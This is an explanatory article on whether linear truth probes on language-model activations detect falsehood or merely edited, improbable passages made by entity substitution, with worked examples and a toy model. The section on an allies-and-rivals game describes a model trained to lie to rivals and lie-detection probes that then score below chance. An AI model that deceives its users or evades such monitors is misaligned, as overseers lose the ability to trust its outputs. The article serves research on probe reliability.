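# Substitution artifacts: when truth probes detect edited passages instead of false ones

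## Conflict passages, entity substitution and probes

A language model turns the text in its prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and many researchers have asked whether these contain information about whether the text is true. Testing this requires false text, ideally text that matches a true passage in every other respect. The easy way to get it is to change a name in a real passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", leaving the rest unchanged.

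The edited passage is false, but it is also odd. "Taiwan" is an unlikely continuation of "The United States declared war on" and fits badly with the mention of World War I later in the sentence. A classifier that tells the edited passage from the original might be detecting either the falsehood or the oddness, and its accuracy would not show which. A *substitution artifact* is any property other than falsehood that such a swap gives a passage and that a classifier could use.

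### Passages that contradict the model

Longpre and colleagues were studying question-answering systems, not truth. These systems receive a question together with a passage, and the researchers wanted to know whether the answers come from the passage or from *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever the model stored in its weights during training. When the two agree, nobody can tell which one produced the answer, so the researchers used *conflict passages*, which contradict the model's parametric knowledge. In their example, a model given the Taiwan passage and asked whom the US fought in World War I still answered "Germany". Across many such passages, a model they had trained on Natural Questions (real search queries paired with Wikipedia text) rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time.

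Two other kinds of conflict, both listed in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), matter little for truth probes. Passages in one prompt can contradict each other, and parametric knowledge can be inconsistent, so that rephrasing a question changes the answer.

A false passage contradicts a model's parametric knowledge only if the model already knew the fact. Otherwise, a swapped name may contradict nothing, or may even match the model's wrong answer. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, therefore count a fact as known when the model answers the question correctly without a passage. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use a stricter filter. In their simplest conflict passage, Lyon is the capital of France. They keep a question only if the model answers it and four paraphrases correctly without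 the passage, then switches to the false answer when given the passage. The second condition discards every passage that failed to sway the model, which probably includes some of the least plausible swaps.

Truth probes are classifiers that researchers train on activations to separate true text from false. In ordinary text, the facts, popular belief and the surrounding passage mostly agree, so a probe that does well there could be tracking any of them. Conflict passages make them disagree, which lets researchers test which one the probe tracks.

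Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, did this with pairs of sentences, a premise and then a hypothesis whose truth depends on it. They marked each premise as either correct or incorrect. Reversing the marking should push the probe's score for the hypothesis the other way if the model accepts the marking, and have no effect if the model relies on its own prior evaluation of the premise. The scores did change with the premises, but they also changed with irrelevant ones. For probes trained without any premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often shifted the score about as much as the relevant premise did. This is a concern for anyone who edits passages, since a score can change merely because the text did.

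*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) separates belief from fact by having models play historical characters. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote statements that are false today but that the character would have accepted (for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether carries light), and compared them with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false, so present-day truth can't explain a difference in their probe scores. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak in character raised the score of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. That is still well above the average false statement, and Sturgeon and colleagues say their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

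The same worry applies to conflict passages. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far a passage rotates the difference between a model's activations before a true completion and before a false one. Passages that contradicted parametric knowledge rotated it further than passages that agreed. But the contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, and harder to read. Contradiction may well be the cause of the larger rotation, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of length and reading difficulty.

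### How entity substitution works

*Entity substitution* makes a conflict passage by replacing every mention of the answer with another entity. Longpre and colleagues start with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, and proceed as follows.

1. Find questions whose answer is a named entity. They ran spaCy, an open-source language toolkit, over the answers in two question-answering datasets and linked each entity to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts.
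2. Record the entity's type: person, date, number, organization or location. Drop questions whose answer has none of these types.
3. Choose a replacement, according to one of the policies below.
4. Replace every mention of the old answer in the passage. The replacement now counts as the right answer to the question, given the new passage.

Their running example is a passage about the gates of heaven as popular culture pictures them, with Saint Peter on guard.

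| Policy | Where the replacement comes from | Who now guards the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus substitution | A random answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant |
| Type swap substitution | A random answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations |
| Popularity substitution | A Wikidata entity of the same type, with monthly Wikipedia page views in a chosen range | John Wayne |
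| Alias substitution | Another Wikidata name for the same entity | Simon Peter |

Corpus substitution is the standard way to make a conflict. Popularity substitution adds control over how famous the newcomer is. Type swaps are nonsense on purpose, and human raters found them much less fluent than the rest. Alias substitution makes no conflict at all, because Simon Peter *is* Saint Peter and the passage stays as true as it was. That makes it a meaning-preserving edit, and a revealing one. On questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, changing only the alias led it to give some third answer, neither the old name nor the new one, at least 15% of the time. (Strict string matching accounts for part of this, since it counts a variant spelling as a different answer.)

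The procedure doesn't check whether the finished passage is true. A random substitute of the same type is nearly always wrong, but it can be right. If "Germany" had been replaced with "Austria-Hungary", the passage would have correctly answered whom the US fought, and only the date would have been wrong, because the US declared war on Austria-Hungary in December 1917.

In their survey, Shaier and colleagues call entity substitution the most popular way to test systems on conflicting knowledge. Lou and colleagues (2026) use NQ-Swap, a dataset of Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, as one of their two main testbeds. In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the swap in the claim instead of the passage. They replaced one entity in a Wikidata fact with another of the same type, then had Llama 3 70B write a passage supporting the altered claim. The resulting dataset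 has about 7.5 million claim-passage pairs, covering both original and altered claims. Some of the conflicts imitate misinformation, while others imitate change over time (Elon Musk as head of Google in 2035) or ambiguity (a different Elon Musk, who studied at Carnegie Mellon). The last two kinds conflict with what a model has stored, but it would be a stretch to call them false.

### Probes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3 8B. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from these vectors without changing the model.

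The researcher has to choose which activation vector to probe. In the models discussed here, a token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the natural choice is the end of the statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this by running a model on a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's verdict shifted from "false" to "true". The activations that mattered were those over the city's name, the last word of the statement, the punctuation after it, and the tokens where the model was about to give its verdict. Marks and Tegmark chose the punctuation because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" together whether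 true or not.

For longer prompts, researchers usually probe the final token of the whole prompt. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) did this on NQ-Swap in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, training a separate probe for every layer to see where in the model the signal appears.

Two ways of fitting a linear probe are common. *Logistic regression* learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ and turns an activation $x$ into a probability:

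$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The *difference of class means* needs no such optimization. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The score of a new activation is $\theta \cdot x$. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can tilt away from the intended direction when another feature overlaps with it, because it fits the boundary that separates the training data by the widest margin. In their tests, logistic regression and difference of means classified about equally well, but shifting activations along the difference of means changed the model's true-or-false outputs more. Both methods learn about truth only from the labels, so anything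 in the text that correlates with the label can end up in $w$ or $\theta$, including whether a passage was edited, which correlates with falsehood in a dataset made by substitution.

Researchers often report a probe's success as *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true passages 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true passage scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score false passages above true ones. AUROC needs no cutoff score, which is useful when a probe is applied to a new dataset where all the scores have shifted up or down.

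### Surprisal and perplexity

Much of the oddness of "Taiwan" comes down to probability, and a language model supplies the numbers directly. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it after the tokens before it. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a text of $N$ tokens. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, use both with natural logarithms:

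$$s(w_i) = -\ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(w_i)\right)$$

The surprisal of a name that spans several tokens is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. For a sense of scale, Momen and colleagues found that in a sentence beginning "The arrested water", the smallest GPT-2 model gave "arrested" a surprisal of 6.88, a probability of about one in a thousand.

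In the war passage, suppose a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.2 and "Taiwan" 0.0002 after "The United States declared war on" (these numbers are invented). The surprisals are 1.6 and 8.5. If the passage has 20 tokens and the other 19 average a surprisal of 2, the perplexity is $e^{(38+1.6)/20} \approx 7.2$ with "Germany" and $e^{(38+8.5)/20} \approx 10.2$ with "Taiwan". If the passage has 200 tokens and the other 199 have the same average, the perplexities are about 7.4 and 7.6. The difference in surprisal at the name is unchanged, but averaging over more tokens nearly hides it, so two texts with similar perplexity can still differ sharply at one token.

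The sum also leaves out how an out-of-place name in a real passage changes the probability of the tokens that follow. A token's surprisal depends only on the tokens before it, so the surprisal of "Taiwan" does not reflect the "1917" that comes after it.

### True, supported, edited

People can easily describe a probe as separating "true" from "false" passages when the dataset's labels record something else. Whether a claim is true in the world, whether a passage supports the claim, and whether someone has edited the passage are three different properties.

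*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes truth from support. Under a support criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under a factual criterion, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is untrue. A correct answer with an extra true detail missing from the reference therefore fails under the support criterion but passes under the factual one. This happens often enough to distort results. On 900 answers that people had labeled for factual correctness, automatic labelers using a support criterion tended to err by rejecting correct answers. For most of the AI judges tested, rewording the instructions to focus on facts improved agreement with the human labels.

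Su and colleagues also use a classifier to test whether each passage they generated supports its claim. When the claim has been altered, a passage that passes the test is a good passage supporting a claim that may be false.

In much of the work on NQ-Swap, the labels indicate whether a passage was edited. In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026), each question appears once with a passage that agrees with parametric knowledge, labeled 0, and once with a conflicting passage, labeled 1. Zhao and colleagues label their prompts the same way. Both papers reasonably describe the target as knowledge conflict, not truth, but on this dataset the label is equivalent to which version of the passage the model received.

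The examples so far come out like this:

| Claim | Passage | True in the world | Supported by the passage | Passage edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US declared war on Germany in 1917 | Original | Yes | Yes | No |
| The US declared war on Taiwan in 1917 | "Taiwan" version | No | Yes | Yes |
| The US declared war on Germany in 1917 | "Taiwan" version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Popular culture has Simon Peter guarding the gates of heaven | Alias version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
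| Barack Obama is the current US president | Unedited article from 2010 | No | Yes | No |

From here on, "truth" means truth in the world, as it does for Marks and Tegmark. A "false passage" is one whose key claim is false in that sense, regardless of who wrote it or how well it reads. The unedited Obama article therefore counts as false, and the edited Simon Peter passage counts as true.

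## Why the labels cannot separate "edited" from "false"

Suppose a researcher builds a dataset by entity substitution, with a few thousand real passages, all true, and a copy of each with the answer swapped, all false. She trains a probe with the originals labeled "true" and the copies labeled "false". A colleague who wants an edit detector uses the same activations but labels the originals "unedited" and the copies "edited". Both sets of labels divide the passages into the same two groups. Logistic regression uses only the activations and labels, so it gives both researchers the same $w$ and $b$. The difference of class means also gives them the same $\theta$.

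Held-out accuracy can't settle which name is right. The test passages come from the same procedure as the training passages, so every false one is edited there too, and a probe that is 99% accurate at detecting falsehood is 99% accurate at detecting edits. A larger dataset, another layer or a cleverer classifier would leave the problem as it was. What would help is a passage on which the labels disagree, and the usual dataset has none:

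| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| True | Original passages | (none) |
| False | (none) | Substituted passages |

The probe may be tracking truth or detecting edits. Its score on data whose labels cannot separate the two is no reason to prefer either explanation.

In real datasets, a random substitute is occasionally correct, as "Austria-Hungary" would have been in the war passage. These cases rarely help separate "edited" from "false", because a researcher who labels passages by whether they were edited still marks them "false". Her labels therefore match the edits exactly but are sometimes wrong about truth.

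### A game with allies and rivals

The same ambiguity affects probes meant to catch lying models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) presents a game in which the labels alone can make a truth probe score below chance on a model trained to deceive. Such a score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, it answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the answer.

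Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer. With an ally they are identical, and with a rival they are opposites. A probe that someone fits on ally trials alone could therefore be reading either, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two readings make opposite predictions:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

This holds because flipping every label turns each correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one (ties count as half either way). So a probe that scores 0.1 on rival trials as a truth probe scores 0.9 as a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu confirmed the identity to within rounding error in 751 combinations of model configuration and layer. This only checks the code, because the identity holds whatever the model does.

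The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials over three training runs, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit.

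Mixed fitting also used more examples, about 700 compared with about 350. Jayabahu ran no version with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the successful probe may have detected a retained copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive in this version, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models Jayabahu tested deceived reliably in this version.

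Perfect aliasing between truth and the prescribed answer doesn't always produce a backwards probe. For a Mistral-7B model that learned to give rivals one constant answer, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.969, although its labels were just as ambiguous. In a simpler version of the game, two probes with perfect scores on held-out ally trials scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The ally trials therefore can't show whether a given probe follows truth or the prescribed answer.

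### The same argument for edits

Applying Jayabahu's result to edited passages is an inference, because Jayabahu did not study them. The algebra still holds, since it depends only on labels. "Unedited" replaces "the prescribed answer", the usual substitution dataset replaces the ally trials, and a comparison between true edited passages and false unedited ones replaces the rival trials. In that comparison every true passage is edited and every false one is unedited, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for being unedited must sum to one.

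The 0.006 figure does not apply to a probe trained on swapped passages. How far that probe would fall depends on how strongly the model's activations encode the swap compared with the falsehood, which has to be measured.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) deals with a close relative of this problem. Its subject is false facts that researchers implant in a model by training it on synthetic documents. A probe that picks out the implanted facts might be detecting traces of synthetic training data. The researchers therefore implanted some true facts as well and included them when they trained the probe, so that "implanted" no longer meant "false". (Later sections describe how to do the equivalent with edited passages.)

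### A toy model

A small calculation shows what a probe can do when truth and edits both leave a mark. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first registers truth and centers on +1 for true passages and −1 for false ones. The second registers whether the passage is unedited, twice as strongly, and centers on +2 for unedited passages and −2 for edited ones. Both have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Writing $t$ for truth and $u$ for unedited, each either +1 or −1:

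$$x = (t + \varepsilon_1,\; 2u + \varepsilon_2)$$

1. **Fit the probe.** In the usual dataset, true passages are all unedited and center on $(1, 2)$, while false passages are all edited and center on $(-1, -2)$. The difference of means is $(2, 4)$. Only the direction affects the ranking, so take $\theta = (1, 2)$.
2. **Score a passage.** The score is $\theta \cdot x = t + 4u + (\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2)$, and its noise has variance $1 + 4 = 5$.
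3. **Find the average scores.** They are 5 for true unedited passages, 3 for false unedited, −3 for true edited and −5 for false edited.
4. **Convert to AUROC.** If two groups have Gaussian scores, the difference between a random score from each is also Gaussian, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a proof of the resulting formula, in which $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

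$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

The denominator for this probe is $\sqrt{5 + 5} \approx 3.16$. The averages differ by 10 on the usual data, which gives $\Phi(3.16) \approx 0.999$. They differ by 2 between true and false edited passages, which gives $\Phi(0.63) \approx 0.74$. The difference between true edited and false unedited passages is −6, which gives $\Phi(-1.90) \approx 0.03$. The table also includes, for comparison, a probe that reads only the truth coordinate and one that reads only the edit coordinate.

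| Passages compared | Difference-of-means probe | Truth coordinate only | Edit coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unedited and false edited (the usual data) | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| True edited and false edited | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| True edited and false unedited | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.002 |

On the usual data, the probe that detects only truth has the lowest held-out AUROC of the three. A researcher who chose by that score would reject the only probe that works everywhere.

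The difference-of-means probe responds to truth as well as to edits, as its AUROC of 0.74 among edited passages shows. Someone who tested it only on those passages would think it a mediocre truth probe and would not discover the 0.03. Reversing its sign would turn the 0.03 into 0.97, but it would also turn the 0.999 into 0.001. On a dataset with equal numbers of all four kinds of passage, its AUROC for truth would be about 0.63. If it had been *fitted* on such a dataset, the edit coordinate would have had the same mean in both classes, and the probe would have given it no weight.

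### How much weight a cue gets

The result depends heavily on the strengths, which are invented. If truth has strength $a$ and being unedited has strength $b$, the difference of means gives the coordinates weights proportional to $a$ and $b$. The coordinates themselves also scale with $a$ and $b$, so they contribute to the score in the ratio $a^2$ to $b^2$. An edit signal twice as strong as the truth signal therefore contributes four times as much. The comparison between true edited and false unedited passages comes out at exactly 0.5 if the strengths are equal. It comes out at about 0.83 if the edit signal is half as strong as the truth signal, so a weak artifact makes the probe less accurate but still useful.

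A few exceptions in the training data make little difference. Suppose 5% of the true passages in the original toy model are edited and 5% of the false ones are unedited, all with correct truth labels. The weights shift from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 1.8)$, and the 0.03 rises to about 0.04.

Activations in a real model don't have equal noise in every direction, and then the method of fitting matters too. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prove that the difference of means points in the direction that maximizes a product: how well the direction predicts the label, times how much the activations vary along it. A least-squares probe maximizes prediction alone. So if inserting a strange name moves the activations a long way, the difference of means will tend to give that movement more weight than its reliability as a predictor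 would justify. (In the toy model the two methods agree, because the noise is the same in all directions.)

Linear probes may at least not exaggerate the easy cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They generated each input from two Gaussian features, much as in the toy model, and amplified one feature without making it more predictive. Linear models stayed fairly close to the statistically best mix of the two features. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units made the model rely more on the amplified feature.

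When every false passage is edited, the best combination of features for predicting the labels includes the edit cue, so even an unbiased linear probe will use it. Linear models may also be biased. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show mathematically that in linear networks, features tied to larger clusters of training examples keep more influence on the output even after training, provided the examples within a cluster vary. They studied data in which a minority of examples break the shortcut, as in a substitution dataset where a few swaps happen to produce true passages and are labeled true.

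A mixed probe is therefore the most likely outcome, and results from outside the toy model also look like mixtures. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 pictures in which every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water, then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would get nearly every mismatched picture wrong, and one that used only the bird would do about equally well on all four combinations. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination, which is between these two cases. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly reports that linear probes for image concepts often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

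The closest evidence comes from lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist. Because the system prompt alone showed which answers were true, the researchers also placed both answers under the character's prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, this change lowered one earlier probe's score from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, but barely affected two others.

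They also tested the probes on answers where being correct conflicts with following instructions. A prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, except one that had ranked false answers above true ones in other tests. The probe that scored 0.03 had scored 0.90 on the characters' answers under both arrangements. So a probe can separate true from false well in one dataset and rank them almost perfectly backwards in another, much as in the toy model. These tests show that the failure happens to real probes, but none involved entity substitution, so they don't show how badly it affects probes trained on swapped names.

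### Training models to spot replacements

The toy model takes for granted that activations carry a signal for "unedited". Neural networks can certainly learn one when someone trains them to. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, made this the whole training task. They hid about 15% of the tokens in a text and had a small language model fill the gaps with plausible guesses. The main network then read the completed text and predicted, for every token, whether it was original or replaced. If the small model happened to guess the original token, that token counted as original. The prediction for the token at position $t$, with activation vector $h_t$, was

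$$D(x, t) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t)$$

which is a logistic probe in all but name (it lacks only the offset $b$). The difference is that training also adjusted the network that produced $h_t$.

The labels did not depend on whether a sentence was true. If "large" is changed to "big", the new token is labeled "replaced", even though the sentence is as true as before. The network still learned a good deal about language from the task. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a small ELECTRA model scored 79.9, while a comparable model trained with the same amount of computation to fill in hidden words scored 75.1.

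*Pretrained Encyclopedia* (Xiong, Du and colleagues, 2019) came much closer to today's conflict passages. Xiong, Du and colleagues replaced some of the entities across English Wikipedia with random entities of the same Wikidata type. They made ten copies of each stretch of text with different replacements and never replaced two neighboring entities, partly to avoid sentences that were true by accident. They then trained the network to predict whether each entity had been replaced, using its activations at the words just before and after the name. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues used nearly the same operation, corpus substitution, to create conflicts.

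Xiong and colleagues described the originals as positive knowledge statements and the altered versions as negative ones, and said that the model had to distinguish true from false knowledge, but the labels recorded only whether an entity had been replaced. The model still learned facts. Asked to complete statements such as "the capital of France is", it put a correct entity among its top ten candidates 28.9% of the time on average, compared with 16.3% for GPT-2 and 16.1% for the larger of two BERT models. That makes sense, because when the substitute has the right type, knowing the fact is one of the best ways to notice the swap, so detecting edits in such data is partly the same skill as knowing the truth.

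The fact-completion test can't separate "edited" from "false" either. Xiong and colleagues ranked the candidates by the network's estimate of how likely each name was to be the original, and in a sentence about France's capital, the name that looks original is also the true one. The test included nothing resembling an unedited false sentence.

Both networks could also read the words before and after a name, and they were trained to detect replacements. The models in most truth-probe studies have neither advantage. An ordinary language model learns only to predict the next token, so any edit signal in its activations has to come from how the swap changes the text, including how improbable it makes the name.

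## Inserted entities that are improbable

A random replacement is usually much less probable in context than the name it replaced. Ordinary language models compute these probabilities at every token, so a probe could easily detect improbability instead of falsehood. This possibility is hard to rule out because false sentences tend to be improbable even when unedited.

### Rare names and unexpected names

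An inserted name can be improbable because it is rare everywhere, or because it is common but unexpected in the passage. In Longpre and colleagues' passage about the gates of heaven, an edit could replace Saint Peter with Dajana Eitberger, a German luge racer whom few texts mention, or with John Wayne, whom many texts mention but not as heaven's gatekeeper.

The surprisal of a name $e$ after a context $c$ splits into two matching parts:

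$$-\ln p(e \mid c) = \underbrace{-\ln p(e)}_{\text{rarity}} \; - \; \underbrace{\ln \frac{p(e \mid c)}{p(e)}}_{\text{fit}}$$

Here $p(e)$ is the probability of the name in an average slot of its type, and the fit term measures how far this context raises or lowers it. In the war passage, "Germany" had a probability of 0.2 and "Taiwan" had a probability of 0.0002. Suppose their probabilities in an average country slot are 0.02 and 0.005 (all four numbers are invented). The surprisals differ by 6.9. Rarity contributes 1.4 of this difference, and fit contributes 5.5.

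Whether an inserted entity's rarity gives away the edit depends on where the substitutes come from. If corpus substitution draws each answer about as often as it occurs in the dataset, the substitutes are on average as common as the originals, so rarity reveals little. Rarity reveals more when substitutes are drawn from all of Wikidata, because most of the people in it are obscure. In both cases, a substitute's poor fit with the surrounding text can still reveal the edit.

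*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares published probes, including Marks and Tegmark's, with classifiers that use counts of words and letter sequences instead of a language model. Such classifiers would detect rarer names in edited passages, but would mostly miss common names that don't fit their context. "Taiwan" and "Germany" are both common words, and the counts contain little information about which one belongs after "declared war on".

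### One token in a long passage

In a passage of 200 tokens, the swap from "Germany" to "Taiwan" raises the mean surprisal by only 6.9/200, or about 0.035. Passages differ from one another by far more than that. Suppose that mean surprisal varies across passages with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that surprisal at the answer's own slot varies with a standard deviation of 3 (again invented). If both are roughly Gaussian, the AUROC formula from the toy model gives

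$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.035}{0.3\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.53 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{6.9}{3\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.95$$

for telling edited passages from originals by perplexity and by the name's surprisal, respectively. (Perplexity works much better for comparing an edited passage with its own original, because the rest of the text is the same.)

Most probes read activations at the end of the prompt, which can still draw on the activations at the inserted name. A model could plausibly carry forward information about how surprising the name was, because a passage with one odd claim is more likely to contain others, so the information helps with prediction. Even if the final token is an ordinary period, its activations may reflect a strange name 150 tokens earlier. How strongly they do so is an empirical question that perplexity can't settle.

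If an edit replaces every mention of an entity with "Taiwan", most of the surprise falls on the first mention, because a language model usually gives the word a higher probability once it has appeared.

### Popularity and confidence in older question-answering models

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of rarity directly. They divided the people in Wikidata into five equal bands by page views. For each Natural Questions passage whose answer was a person, they made five versions, each replacing the answer with a person from a different band. In a separate check of 80 to 100 examples, human graders judged 98% of the popularity substitutes grammatical, the same share as for the originals. Damaged grammar therefore probably doesn't explain the results.

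On training questions, the model gave the substitute as its answer more often when the substitute was more popular. When the substitute was obscure, the model more often gave the original answer or a third one. The same was true for development questions whose answers had also appeared in training. Popularity predicted the model's behavior less well for development questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

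All five versions of a passage are false, with rare accidental exceptions, so truth can't explain why the model treats them differently. If a truth probe scored the obscure versions lower than the famous ones, truth couldn't explain that difference either. But Longpre and colleagues recorded answers, not activations, so their experiment doesn't show how a probe would respond.

They also measured how often the model was more confident in its answer to the original than in its answer to the version with a corpus substitute. If the swap made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

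| Questions | Overall | When the model gave the substitute | When it gave a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.2% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Development, no answers shared with training | 64.1% | 52.0% | 83.5% |

When the question was unfamiliar and the model accepted the new name, its confidence barely distinguished the two versions (52.0%). The swap affected confidence most when the model did not settle on either name.

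These percentages probably overstate the effect. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, which favors the original. Confidence in an answer also differs from the surprisal of the passage. They used T5, a 2019 model, and fine-tuned it to answer questions, so the percentages may not apply to the models in current probe studies.

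### Truth against probability in short statements

Marks and Tegmark made the first careful attempt to separate truth from probability in a truth probe. For short statements built from templates, they measured how closely truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement.

| Template | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| The city of [city] is in [country]. | 0.85 |
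| The Spanish word "[word]" means "[English word]". | 0.95 |
| The city of [city] is not in [country]. | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word "[word]" does not mean "[English word]". | −0.89 |

For the plain statements, a probe that measured only probability would look like an excellent truth probe. Negation reverses the relationship between probability and truth because the model still favors the associated word. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. "Peru" would make it true, but people have little reason to write that Paris isn't in Peru.

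A probe that tracks probability should therefore label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on plain and negated statements together makes probability much less predictive of the label, because higher probability goes with truth in one half of the data and with falsehood in the other. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved the probes on other datasets, mainly on the negated translations.

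A similar shift occurs across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true in the plain city statements is roughly opposite to the one in the negated statements. In deeper layers the two directions become perpendicular, and later they align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association (Paris goes with France) and that a more abstract feature, closer to truth, becomes prominent later. If so, a probe on an early layer is more likely to detect a misplaced name instead of a false claim.

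Their other control was a dataset called "likely", which contains no factual statements to judge. They had LLaMA-13B generate up to 100 tokens of free text, then ended each text with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The texts include a blurb for a market report on knitted sweaters and a programmer's question about Python. They labeled each text only by whether its last token was likely.

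Probes trained on "likely" were accurate on some true-or-false datasets, such as the plain translations, but did worse than chance on others, especially those where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. A probability probe is therefore a poor truth probe in general, and the models' activations linearly encode information relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

The causal experiments are less tidy. Marks and Tegmark gave the model a translation statement followed by "This statement is:" and shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a probe's direction. They scored the effect as

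$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The superscripts stand for true (+) and false (−) statements, and the star marks the shifted run. A score of 0 means that the shift did nothing. A score of 1 means that the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labeled genuinely true ones. The reverse experiment, from true to false, works the same way. These are the scores for difference-of-means probes:

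| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Likely" | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

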